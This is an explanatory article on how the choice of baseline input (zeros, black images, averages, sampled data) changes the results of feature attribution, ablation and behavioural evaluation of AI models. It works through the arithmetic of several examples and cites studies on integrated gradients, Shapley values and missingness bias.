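# Neutral inputs and baselines in the interpretation and evaluation of AI models

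## What a neutral input is used for

Researchers who study an AI model often compare its response to a real input with its response to a second input that should carry no information, such as a black picture for an image model, or an empty prompt or the text "N/A" for a chatbot. They call the second input the baseline, and describe it as neutral when they expect it to add nothing of its own. This practice is so routine that many papers never discuss which baseline they chose, although the choice can determine the result, as a case from climate science shows.

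Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small neural network on 70 simulated climates and tested it on ten more. The network takes a map of one year's surface air temperatures at 10,512 grid points and estimates that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations to remove the chance weather of any single one. For one simulation's map of 2022, it gave 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. The researchers then asked which regions had produced that estimate.

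They first compared the 2022 map with a map of zeros, for which the network gives roughly 0°C. Most of the credit went to the belt between 55°S and 55°N, where the tropics and subtropics store the sun's heat. Next they used the average map for 1850 to 1880, for which the network gives 14.1°C. The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas and the Southern Ocean stood out, and many parts of the deep tropics no longer did. With the average for 2070 to 2100 as the baseline, most of the globe received negative credit, because the comparison was now with a period 2.6 degrees warmer than 2022.

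The change came from the baseline. The network, the 2022 map and the prediction stayed the same, and two different methods of sharing out credit gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. With the zero map as the baseline, the researchers were asking why the planet is not at freezing point, and with the older climate they were asking why 2022 was 1.3 degrees warmer than the nineteenth century. Both are fair questions, but a reader who took the result from the zero baseline for an account of global warming would be badly misled.

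Every comparison of this sort has the same form. The researcher takes the result on the real input x, takes the result on the baseline x′, and subtracts:

f(x) − f(x′)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that divide this difference among the parts of an input. The usual choices for x′ it lists are a row of zeros, the population mean, examples drawn from the training data, and a constructed reference such as a blurred copy of the image. The survey concludes that no such method is free of assumptions. The formula shows why, because one of its two terms comes from the baseline, so anything odd the model does with x′ affects the result. Odd behaviour is a real possibility when the baseline is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The zero map was off-distribution, because no simulated year had 0°C everywhere.

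### Inputs, activations and behaviour

Several kinds of research use the same subtraction but have different names for it. A model's input is what it receives when someone uses it, such as a photograph, a prompt or a loan application. The separate parts of the input, such as pixels, words or entries on the application, are called features.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as taking in data and transforming its internal activations, step by step, to produce an output. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that one internal part of the network computes on a given input.

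An attribution divides a model's output among the features of its input. In the climate case, the features were grid points, and their shares, measured in degrees, added up to the difference between the two outputs. Researchers also assign credit to parts inside the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that both kinds of work rely on the same few techniques. The simplest is to change a feature or an internal part and see how the output changes.

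Ablation uses a baseline inside the network rather than at the input. The researcher replaces a component's activation with a value that should carry no information about the input, and measures how much worse the model does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) expresses this as the gap in performance between the ablated model and the intact one. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), the component's average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on some other input (resample ablation).

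A behavioural evaluation leaves the inside alone and scores what comes out. The researcher runs the model on a set of prompts and counts how often it answers correctly, say, or refuses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an intergovernmental body, uses the term "propensity evaluations" for tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Many findings of this kind are differences between two conditions, such as the refusal rate with an image attached minus the refusal rate without one. (Evaluators also speak of a "human baseline", the score that people get on the same test. That is a yardstick for the score, and a different thing from a baseline input.)

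### One product, four baselines

Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, f = x₁ × x₂, and the input is (3, 2), so the output is 6. How much of that output is attributed to x₁ depends on the baseline.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) studies a procedure called Baseline Shapley. With two features, the procedure starts with both at their baseline values. It switches one feature to its real value and credits that feature with the resulting change in the output, then does the same with the other. Since the order can affect the credit, the procedure averages each feature's credit over both orders.

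With (0, 0) as the baseline, changing x₁ to 3 first leaves the output at 3 × 0 = 0, so none of the output is attributed to x₁. Changing x₂ from 0 to 2 then raises the output to 6, all of which is attributed to x₂. If x₂ is changed first, all 6 is attributed to x₁ instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 3.

Now start from (1, 1), where the output is already 1 and only 5 remains to share. If x₁ goes first, the output rises from 1 to 3 and then, with x₂, from 3 to 6, so the credits are 2 and 3. If x₂ goes first, it raises the output from 1 to 2, and x₁ takes it from 2 to 6, so x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets 1. The averages are 3 and 2. Two further baselines work out the same way:

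| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to share | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

For the same model and input, one analyst could report that the two features matter equally, another that only x₁ matters, and a third that only x₂ does. The model outputs zero at all three analysts' baselines, so an output of zero is not enough to justify a baseline.

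A little algebra shows where the credit goes. Write the baseline as (b₁, b₂). The credit to x₁ is then

(x₁ − b₁) × (x₂ + b₂) / 2

and the credit to x₂ is the mirror image. The first factor is the distance of x₁ from its own baseline. If that distance is zero, x₁ gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it; hence the zeros in the last two rows. The second factor is the trouble. It contains b₂, the baseline value of the *other* feature, so a decision about how to represent the absence of x₂ changes the importance of x₁.

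Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's response along a straight line from baseline to input, gives exactly the same shares as Baseline Shapley for any simple product. Averaging over orders therefore does not explain those shares. The two methods differ on more complicated functions. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from integrated gradients and 170 and 46 from Baseline Shapley, a difference of only 10 points out of 216.

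In the additive model f = x₁ + x₂, at the same input, x₁ gets 3 − b₁ and x₂ gets 2 − b₂, whichever is changed first. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) reduces x₂'s credit to 0 and leaves x₁'s at 3, whereas in the product the same change doubled x₁'s credit. The choice of baseline can therefore change every feature's credit in an additive model, and even the ranking of the features, but one feature's baseline value can affect another's credit only if the model has interactions.

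When a model is nonlinear, a feature's distance from the baseline no longer determines its credit. Suppose the output rises by 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x₁ = 3, the feature gets a credit of 1 against a baseline of 0 but no credit against a baseline of 2, even though x₁ is 1 above that baseline.

The climate network is probably near the additive end, since Mamalakis and colleagues describe its task as semi-linear. Much of the switch from the tropics to the Himalayas may reflect distance from the baseline, because the tropics are far above 0°C but only slightly above their own nineteenth-century temperatures. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a variable may seem important simply because its value differs most from the baseline. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations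 that is a standard example of chaos. The system's states trace out two lobes, and with the average state as the baseline, importance was roughly similar in both. With an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe as the baseline, importance fell to almost nothing nearby and grew towards the right lobe.

### How far the answer moves

Baseline sensitivity is how much a result changes when one plausible baseline replaces another. It varies a great deal and has to be measured.

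*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a quality score for explanations of 500 photographs, where higher is better. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score for integrated gradients, from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's new method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345, but whether it beat a third method still depended on the baseline. It scored 0.345 against the third method's 0.254 with the all-zero image, and 0.325 against 0.332 with the average colour. Scoring an explanation can also require a baseline, because many scores are computed by replacing features with something else. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to that choice too.

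The choice of blank image sometimes makes little difference. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) replaced the picture in a set of questions with a blank one and counted how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, answered instead of declining. The rate was 72.6% with a black image, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with random noise and 74.6% with grey. These differences are well within the margin of error, so any of the four is suitable for this test. The result does not show that a blank image works as well as no image.

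### Six meanings of "neutral"

Part of the difficulty is that people use one word for at least six ideas.

- *Absent*: the baseline stands for a feature not being there, as a black patch is often taken to stand for a missing piece of a photograph.
- *Typical*: the baseline is an average or ordinary case, such as the mean of the training data.
- *Undecided in output*: the model leans no way on the baseline, as when a classifier gives every class the same probability.
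- *Content-free*: a human reader finds nothing in the baseline to respond to, as with "N/A" or an empty string.
- *Default*: the baseline is what the model receives when nobody chooses otherwise, such as the standard system message, the instruction that comes before the user's text in a chat model's input.
- *Matched*: the baseline copies the real input except for the information under study, like a prompt with only the names changed.

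An input can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zero is usually used to represent absence, but in the raw units of the Lorenz system it is a state that the system never visits. Higgs and colleagues point out that zero becomes the average state once a researcher standardises the data by subtracting the mean. Zero then represents a typical state rather than an absent one, even though the explanation method is the same.

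A photograph that is half cat and half dog may leave a classifier completely undecided, even though it is full of content. A blank white image has no content, but in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that attaching one to a written request clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 model settings they tried. A default system message may contain only instructions.

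Matched baselines are perhaps the easiest to misread, because they seem carefully chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an applicant turned down for a loan by a bank's model. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever the applicant cannot change, such as age, and differs on things like a high school diploma. By the same arithmetic as in the product example, age then gets a credit of exactly zero. That suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next. But age would get zero credit even if the model penalised older people, so the result would not help a regulator who wants to know whether it does.

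## Zeros and black images as the absence of information

To find out what a feature contributes, a researcher would like to run the model without it, but most networks need a value for every input. An image classifier built for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, needs 150,528 numbers every time it runs. The researcher therefore has to replace the feature's values with other numbers, usually zeros. If pixel values run from 0 for dark to 1 for full brightness, the replaced pixels are black.

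The appeal of zero comes from simple models such as weighted sums, where a feature set to zero adds nothing, whatever its weight. In a deep network, a zero input also adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, but each sum includes a constant, called a bias, which training has tuned to ordinary inputs. When the whole input is zero, these sums equal their biases, and the output the network computes from them could be almost anything.

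### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the black image with an argument about blame. When people blame a cause for something, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A baseline plays the part of the world without the cause, and for most networks, they argue, there is a natural one at which the prediction is neutral. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i this credit:

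IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x and x′ are again the input and the baseline, and f is the model's output, such as the probability of "killer whale". As α rises from 0 to 1, the baseline fades into the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly, and the integral averages that rate over all values of α. The credit for feature i is this average multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline.

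The method averages slopes because the slope at the real input can mislead. In the earlier example, the output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so a method that used only this slope would give x no credit, even though the output depends only on x. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which equals the full change in output.

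Integrated gradients also has a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The credits add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, because summing slope times distance along a line gives the total change along it. Software approximates the integral by summing over a finite number of faded copies. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 copies usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is further off, the analyst should use more copies.

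Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. It does explain why "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with an output near zero. The credits then add up to almost the whole output, and a reader can interpret them without considering the baseline. For one molecule in a drug-screening model, the paper could report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

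An output near zero is not enough to make an input a good baseline, as the product of two numbers showed, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a further reason. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the credits for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the altered microscope. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal. Random noise would meet this condition as well as black does. The paper's reason for preferring black is that edges may look cleaner in the resulting maps, which is not evidence about the model.

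For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that no real word has this embedding. They justify the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limit of unimportance.

### Black pixels on a black baseline

As in the product example, a feature at its baseline value gets no credit because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A black pixel therefore gets no credit against a black baseline, and nearly black pixels get less credit because their factor is close to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with the image classifier Inception V4. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but the attribution map left out the animal's black parts. *Understanding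 Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with another classifier, whose maps mostly missed dark objects.

With a white baseline, x′ᵢ is 1, so the white patches on the whale receive no credit. A black pixel now has a factor of −1, the largest possible in size, and receives positive credit if darkening it raises the score. A pure red pixel has the values (1, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, so only its red value can receive credit against a black baseline, and only its green and blue values can against a white one. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any single-colour baseline has a blind spot of this kind.

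Sturmfels and colleagues note that giving no credit to features that match the baseline is part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should get no credit. But the whale's black skin is not missing. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to a point made by Ancona and colleagues: the baseline value has to come from the same range as real inputs, so a placeholder can't be distinguished from a real feature with the same value.

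The 2020 comparison tried several replacements for black. One was the valid image farthest from the photograph. It has no blind spot, but it hardly represents absence because it contains a great deal of information about the photograph. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to people, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so such pixels get little credit while fine detail gets a lot. Random noise can match the real pixel by chance, though averaging over many draws reduces this problem. Sturmfels and colleagues scored the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the top-ranked pixels. The order of the baselines depended partly on how they removed the pixels, and they did not name a best baseline.

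The fade from black causes another problem. Sarpong and Commey observe that a straight line from zero starts outside the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. In the examples that Sturmfels and colleagues plot, the output for the correct class rose sharply early in the fade, at small values of α, and then levelled off. Much of the credit therefore came from very dim copies of the photograph, and the network had probably seldom seen images that dim.

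### The same model with its inputs shifted

The number zero also depends on how someone chose to encode the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The digits are white on black, with 0 for black and 1 for white. They then made a twin network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. The twin had identical weights, and they changed only the biases in the first layer to cancel the shift:

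w(x − 1) + (b + w) = wx + b

Every later step was therefore the same, and both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. An explanation of one ought to apply to the other. But with zero as the baseline, integrated gradients produced different maps. In the original encoding, zero is black, so the background can get no credit. In the shifted encoding, zero is white, so the fully white parts of the digit get none. The maps agreed again when the baseline was the darkest value in the data (0 for one network and −1 for the other).

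This repair worked only because the shift was the same for every pixel. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to the inputs and again adjusted the biases to cancel it, no single darkest value could match the pattern, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanation. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

The test shows that zero is not a safe default, but it does not seem to refute integrated gradients, though it is sometimes read that way. The slopes are the same in both networks, so if the analyst shifts the baseline by exactly the amount that the data shifted, the credits are identical, whether or not the shift contains a cat. Kindermans and colleagues concede something similar about normalising the data, but reply that it protects only against shifts the analyst has thought of. Subtracting the mean, the routine step that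 made zero an average state in the Lorenz example, can also turn a black baseline into a grey one without anyone intending it.

### Black patches and missingness bias

Many explanation methods black out only part of the picture and record how the prediction changes. The network then receives a photograph with black squares in it, and it may respond to the squares themselves.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how often this happens. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and removed more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers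 that also encodes the patch's position. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted the tokens for ViT-S.

With black patches, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly across classes, and it often kept its original answer with large parts of the picture missing. When its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

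For the convolutional network, filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly make out what was in a fully blurred picture, so blurring had not really removed the information.

Deleting a token is closer to real absence because nothing takes its place. After the first step, a transformer works on a set of tokens, and the set can be of any size. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network still has the information that a paw was at the bottom left. There is no colour to choose and no edge around the hole. A smaller set of tokens is still unusual for a network trained on complete pictures, so it was not obvious in advance that deletion would work. The best evidence that it did is a retraining experiment.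 Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks on pictures with half the patches removed. This changed the behaviour of the convolutional network a great deal and that of the transformer hardly at all. (Retraining is therefore a possible cure for a convolutional network, but the analyst then explains a different network from the one in use.)

The main comparison changes both the type of network and the way patches are removed. In an additional experiment, patches were also painted black for the transformer, which still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with deletion. A good part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself rather than from the way patches are removed.

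The bias also made explanations unreliable. LIME, a widely used method, makes many copies of a picture (1,000 in this study) with random patches removed. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches are present, and uses the model's weights as the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill-in colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random lists of patches would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were deleted, so the fill-in colour was never used.

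In a more informative check, the researchers removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, removing randomly ranked patches changed about as many predictions as removing LIME's choices, because the black squares themselves caused most of the changes. For the transformer, removing LIME's choices changed clearly more predictions than removing random patches.

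### Correcting the bias afterwards

Black patches can also cause errors in transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified a complete scan as "tumour", but classified it as "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible.

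They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on masked ones:

bias = Σ q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the same share for masked inputs, and the sum runs over all classes. The bias is zero if the two shares are equal for every class. If a model classifies half of all complete scans and 90% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms.

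This measure has two weaknesses. It uses only totals, so a model that wrongly switched ten scans to "healthy" and ten others to "tumour" would score zero. It also counts some reasonable changes as bias, because "healthy" is a sensible answer when the mask covers the tumour. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, were left unmasked, which partly addresses the second weakness.

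Their correction, called MCal, leaves the model untouched and adjusts its output. A classifier produces a list of raw scores z, one for each class, and MCal replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a square table of numbers and b is a list. With the four diagnoses in the brain data, that makes 16 numbers in W and four in b. To find them, the researchers collect pairs of complete and masked inputs and adjust W and b until the corrected scores for the masked input favour the class that the model chose for the complete one. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which the training could get stuck. They fit a separate correction for each level of masking, since the bias depends strongly on how much is missing.

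On one of three medical image datasets, the bias fell by about 95%, from 0.170 to 0.0088. On one of three datasets of tabular records, it fell from 0.102 to 0.00002. Accuracy did not drop, even on complete inputs. MCal often beat retraining the whole model when it used a separate correction for each level of masking, but it usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all levels.

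In the same experiments, leaving inputs out entirely worked less well than it did for Jain and colleagues, and even models that accept missing inputs can respond to them badly. On that image dataset, a transformer modified to ignore the masked patches still had a bias of 0.150. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that accepts missing values directly, was more biased on two of the tabular datasets when the researchers left the values missing than when they filled in averages.

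Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, since such a small adjustment removes it. That is fair for the bias as they measure it, but they always train MCal to match the answer for the complete input, even when the mask hides the tumour. If information about the tumour were really missing, the model's confidence that there is one should fall, and MCal's training includes no examples of this. MCal makes the model's answers on masked inputs resemble its usual answers, which is useful for methods such as LIME, but it does not make the mask represent an absence of information.

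### When zero does mean absence

Word counts are among the inputs best suited to a baseline of zero. Suppose a spam filter scores an email as 2 × (number of times "prize" appears) − 1 × (number of times "regards" appears). An email that contains "prize" three times and doesn't contain "regards" scores 6. With zero counts as the baseline, "prize" gets all 6 points and "regards" gets none. Deleting every occurrence of a word makes its count zero, and the filter routinely processes zero counts because any one email lacks most of the words in the language.

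Even here, a baseline of zero can never give credit to the absence of a feature. If ordinary emails contain "regards" once, its absence from this email is part of the reason for the high score. An ordinary email with no prizes and one "regards" scores −1. This email scores 7 points higher, and the missing "regards" accounts for 1 of those points.

A black baseline is a much worse choice for a scan with a dark tumour. Suppose a model's output is the brightness of the surrounding tissue minus the brightness of a suspicious spot. If the tissue is at 0.6 and the spot at 0.1, the output is 0.5. The table compares a black baseline with a healthy scan, in which the spot is as bright as its surroundings.

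| Baseline (tissue, spot) | Output at baseline | Credit to tissue | Credit to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Healthy scan (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both baselines give an output of zero, and both sets of credits add up to 0.5, but with the black baseline the tumour counts as slight evidence against a tumour, because black is even darker than the spot. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that standard baselines may match the brightness of diseased tissue by coincidence. It proposes a stricter requirement, "semantic missingness", under which the baseline must have an output near zero for the disease, look like a plausible scan and stay close to the patient's own scan.

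This casts some doubt on an early success of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it, with a black baseline, to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Because the insides of the lesions got negative credit and the rims got positive credit, the researchers concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. They may be right, but if the lesions were darker than the surrounding retina, a black baseline could produce negative credit inside them even for a network that relied on their darkness.

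The problem with temperature is different, because its zero is a convention. Suppose a model predicts that electricity use rises by 3 units per degree. On a day at 20°C, with zero as the baseline, temperature is credited with 60 units. Converting the data to kelvin and adjusting the model's constant to match leaves every prediction the same but raises the credit to about 879. The digit experiment involved the same kind of shift. Neither zero represents a missing temperature reading. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example: a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but against a baseline of zero it would get no credit for the patient's high risk.

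A model can also learn from real gaps in its data. Clouds, for example, leave missing pixels in satellite images. In *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection*, Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues (2025) found that the number of missing pixels in an image was related to whether it was labelled as showing a methane plume. A model trained on such images learned this association and overlooked plumes in images with many missing pixels. Filling in the gaps or resampling the training data significantly reduced this bias without making detection worse overall.

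## Averages, random examples and undecided outputs as baselines

Many of the problems with zeros and black images arise because these inputs are unlike the data. A researcher can avoid some of these problems by taking the baseline from the data, so that it represents a typical case. Another option is to choose an input for which the model favours no answer, whatever that input looks like. Neither kind of baseline represents absence, so explanations based on them mean something different from those based on a blank input.

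### The average input and the average output

The average temperature map for 1850 to 1880 was a reasonable baseline for the climate network partly because it still looks like a temperature map. Averages of other data can look unlike any real example. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so the average of thousands of photographs is a greyish blur. If half the patients in a dataset carry a gene variant, coded as 1, and the other half don't, coded as 0, the average is 0.5. No patient in the training data has that value, so the average input is off-distribution.

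The output on the average input can also differ from the average output. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half. The model gives 0.25 for the average input, (0.5, 0.5), but its average output is 0.5, because it gives 0 for half of the data and 1 for the other half.

Many analysts therefore use real inputs as baselines, a large number of them, and average the resulting credits. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Random Baseline Shapley when the credits come from Baseline Shapley. The version for integrated gradients is expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced so that nobody would have to specify a single baseline:

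EGᵢ(x) = E[ IGᵢ(x, x′) ]

IGᵢ(x, x′) is the credit that integrated gradients gives to feature i with x′ as the baseline, and E is the average over baselines picked at random from the data. By completeness, the averaged credits add up to

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over the data. In the product example, take the input (1, 1). Half of the baselines are (0, 0) and give each feature a credit of 0.5, and the other half are (1, 1) and give nothing. The average is 0.25 each, and the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the average input as the only baseline, each feature would get 0.375.

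Sampling real inputs changes the question to "why this output and not the usual one?" Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this question particularly useful for outliers. A feature gets little credit for having an ordinary value. Suppose the model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in half of them, x₁ gets a credit of 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.5.

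Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value moves the output further from its average. Their reply seems right, given the question, but it means the credits depend on the population as well as the model. A bank that compares a rejected applicant with all applicants will get different credits from a bank that compares the same applicant with successful ones.

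Averaging over many baselines reduces the blind spot of a black image, but it also lets positive and negative credits cancel. In an additive model, a feature with the value 5 gets +3 against a baseline of 2 and −3 against a baseline of 8. These average to zero even if the output depends heavily on that feature. Even when the baselines are real photographs, the path of integrated gradients still passes through unrealistic blends of two photographs.

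Using more baselines takes more computation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports on using explanations to guide a network's training. More reference samples gave better networks, but with 32 samples per explanation the computation took about 130 times as long as with the faster method the paper proposes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build a set of baselines from the image being explained. Each baseline keeps a random selection of the image's patches and fills the others with a default value. The analyst still has to choose that default, so the original problem of choosing a baseline value remains.

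### Whether absent features should fit the ones that stay

Shapley methods keep some features of the input being explained and replace the others with other values. If an analyst keeps an applicant's age of 19 and takes the employment history from a random applicant, the model may score a 19-year-old with thirty years of experience. The analyst could instead take the employment history only from other 19-year-olds, and researchers disagree about which approach is correct.

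Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep their real values. With independent replacement, the analyst draws the remaining features from the data without regard to the kept ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

With conditional replacement, the analyst averages only over cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows the difference. The model is f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The input is (1, 1).

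| | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, no feature kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x₁ kept | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only x₂ kept | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output, both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is kept. Independent replacement draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional replacement raises it to 1, because every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. Under conditional replacement, adding x₂ therefore raises the average output by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.25.

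Janzing and colleagues consider a credit of 0.25 plainly wrong for a feature that the model never uses. They trace the error to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. An analyst who observes x₂ = 1 learns something about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 inside the computer does not change x₁. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so an analyst who wants the effect of one input should set it and leave the others at their natural distribution. The popular software package SHAP defined its credits with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" the approximation.

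Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model they trained on real records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement gave credit to the other seven as well. They point out that an auditor checking whether a model ignores some feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

They also found conditional replacement unstable. Suppose none of a patient's ten values appears in any other patient's record. Whichever feature comes first then receives the whole difference from the average, so averaging over orders gives all features equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to make every value unique and produce this result. An analyst can average over similar patients instead of identical ones, but the credits then depend on how "similar" is defined.

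Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional replacement, mainly because independent replacement constantly feeds the network off-distribution inputs. With handwritten digits, for example, independent replacement mixes pixels from several digits into images that don't look like any digit.

To show that this leads to errors, they generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and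 two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Independent replacement had mixed features from different cases, which created artificial outliers, so the real outlier was being compared with other outliers.

In one experiment, they took a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 and trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the credit for sex fell to zero under independent replacement. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks. The two methods differ because other features can reveal a person's sex, so a developer can rewrite a model to compute the same predictions without reading the entry for sex.

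In the small example, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on every case that ever occurs. Independent replacement gives (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second, while conditional replacement gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. An engineer who may one day feed the model cases in which x₁ and x₂ differ needs independent replacement, while someone who wants to know which features carry the information behind the predictions needs conditional replacement. Frye and colleagues confirmed this use of conditional replacement with survey data on drug use. They retrained a model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and found that the accuracy gained from adding a feature agreed with its credit under conditional replacement.

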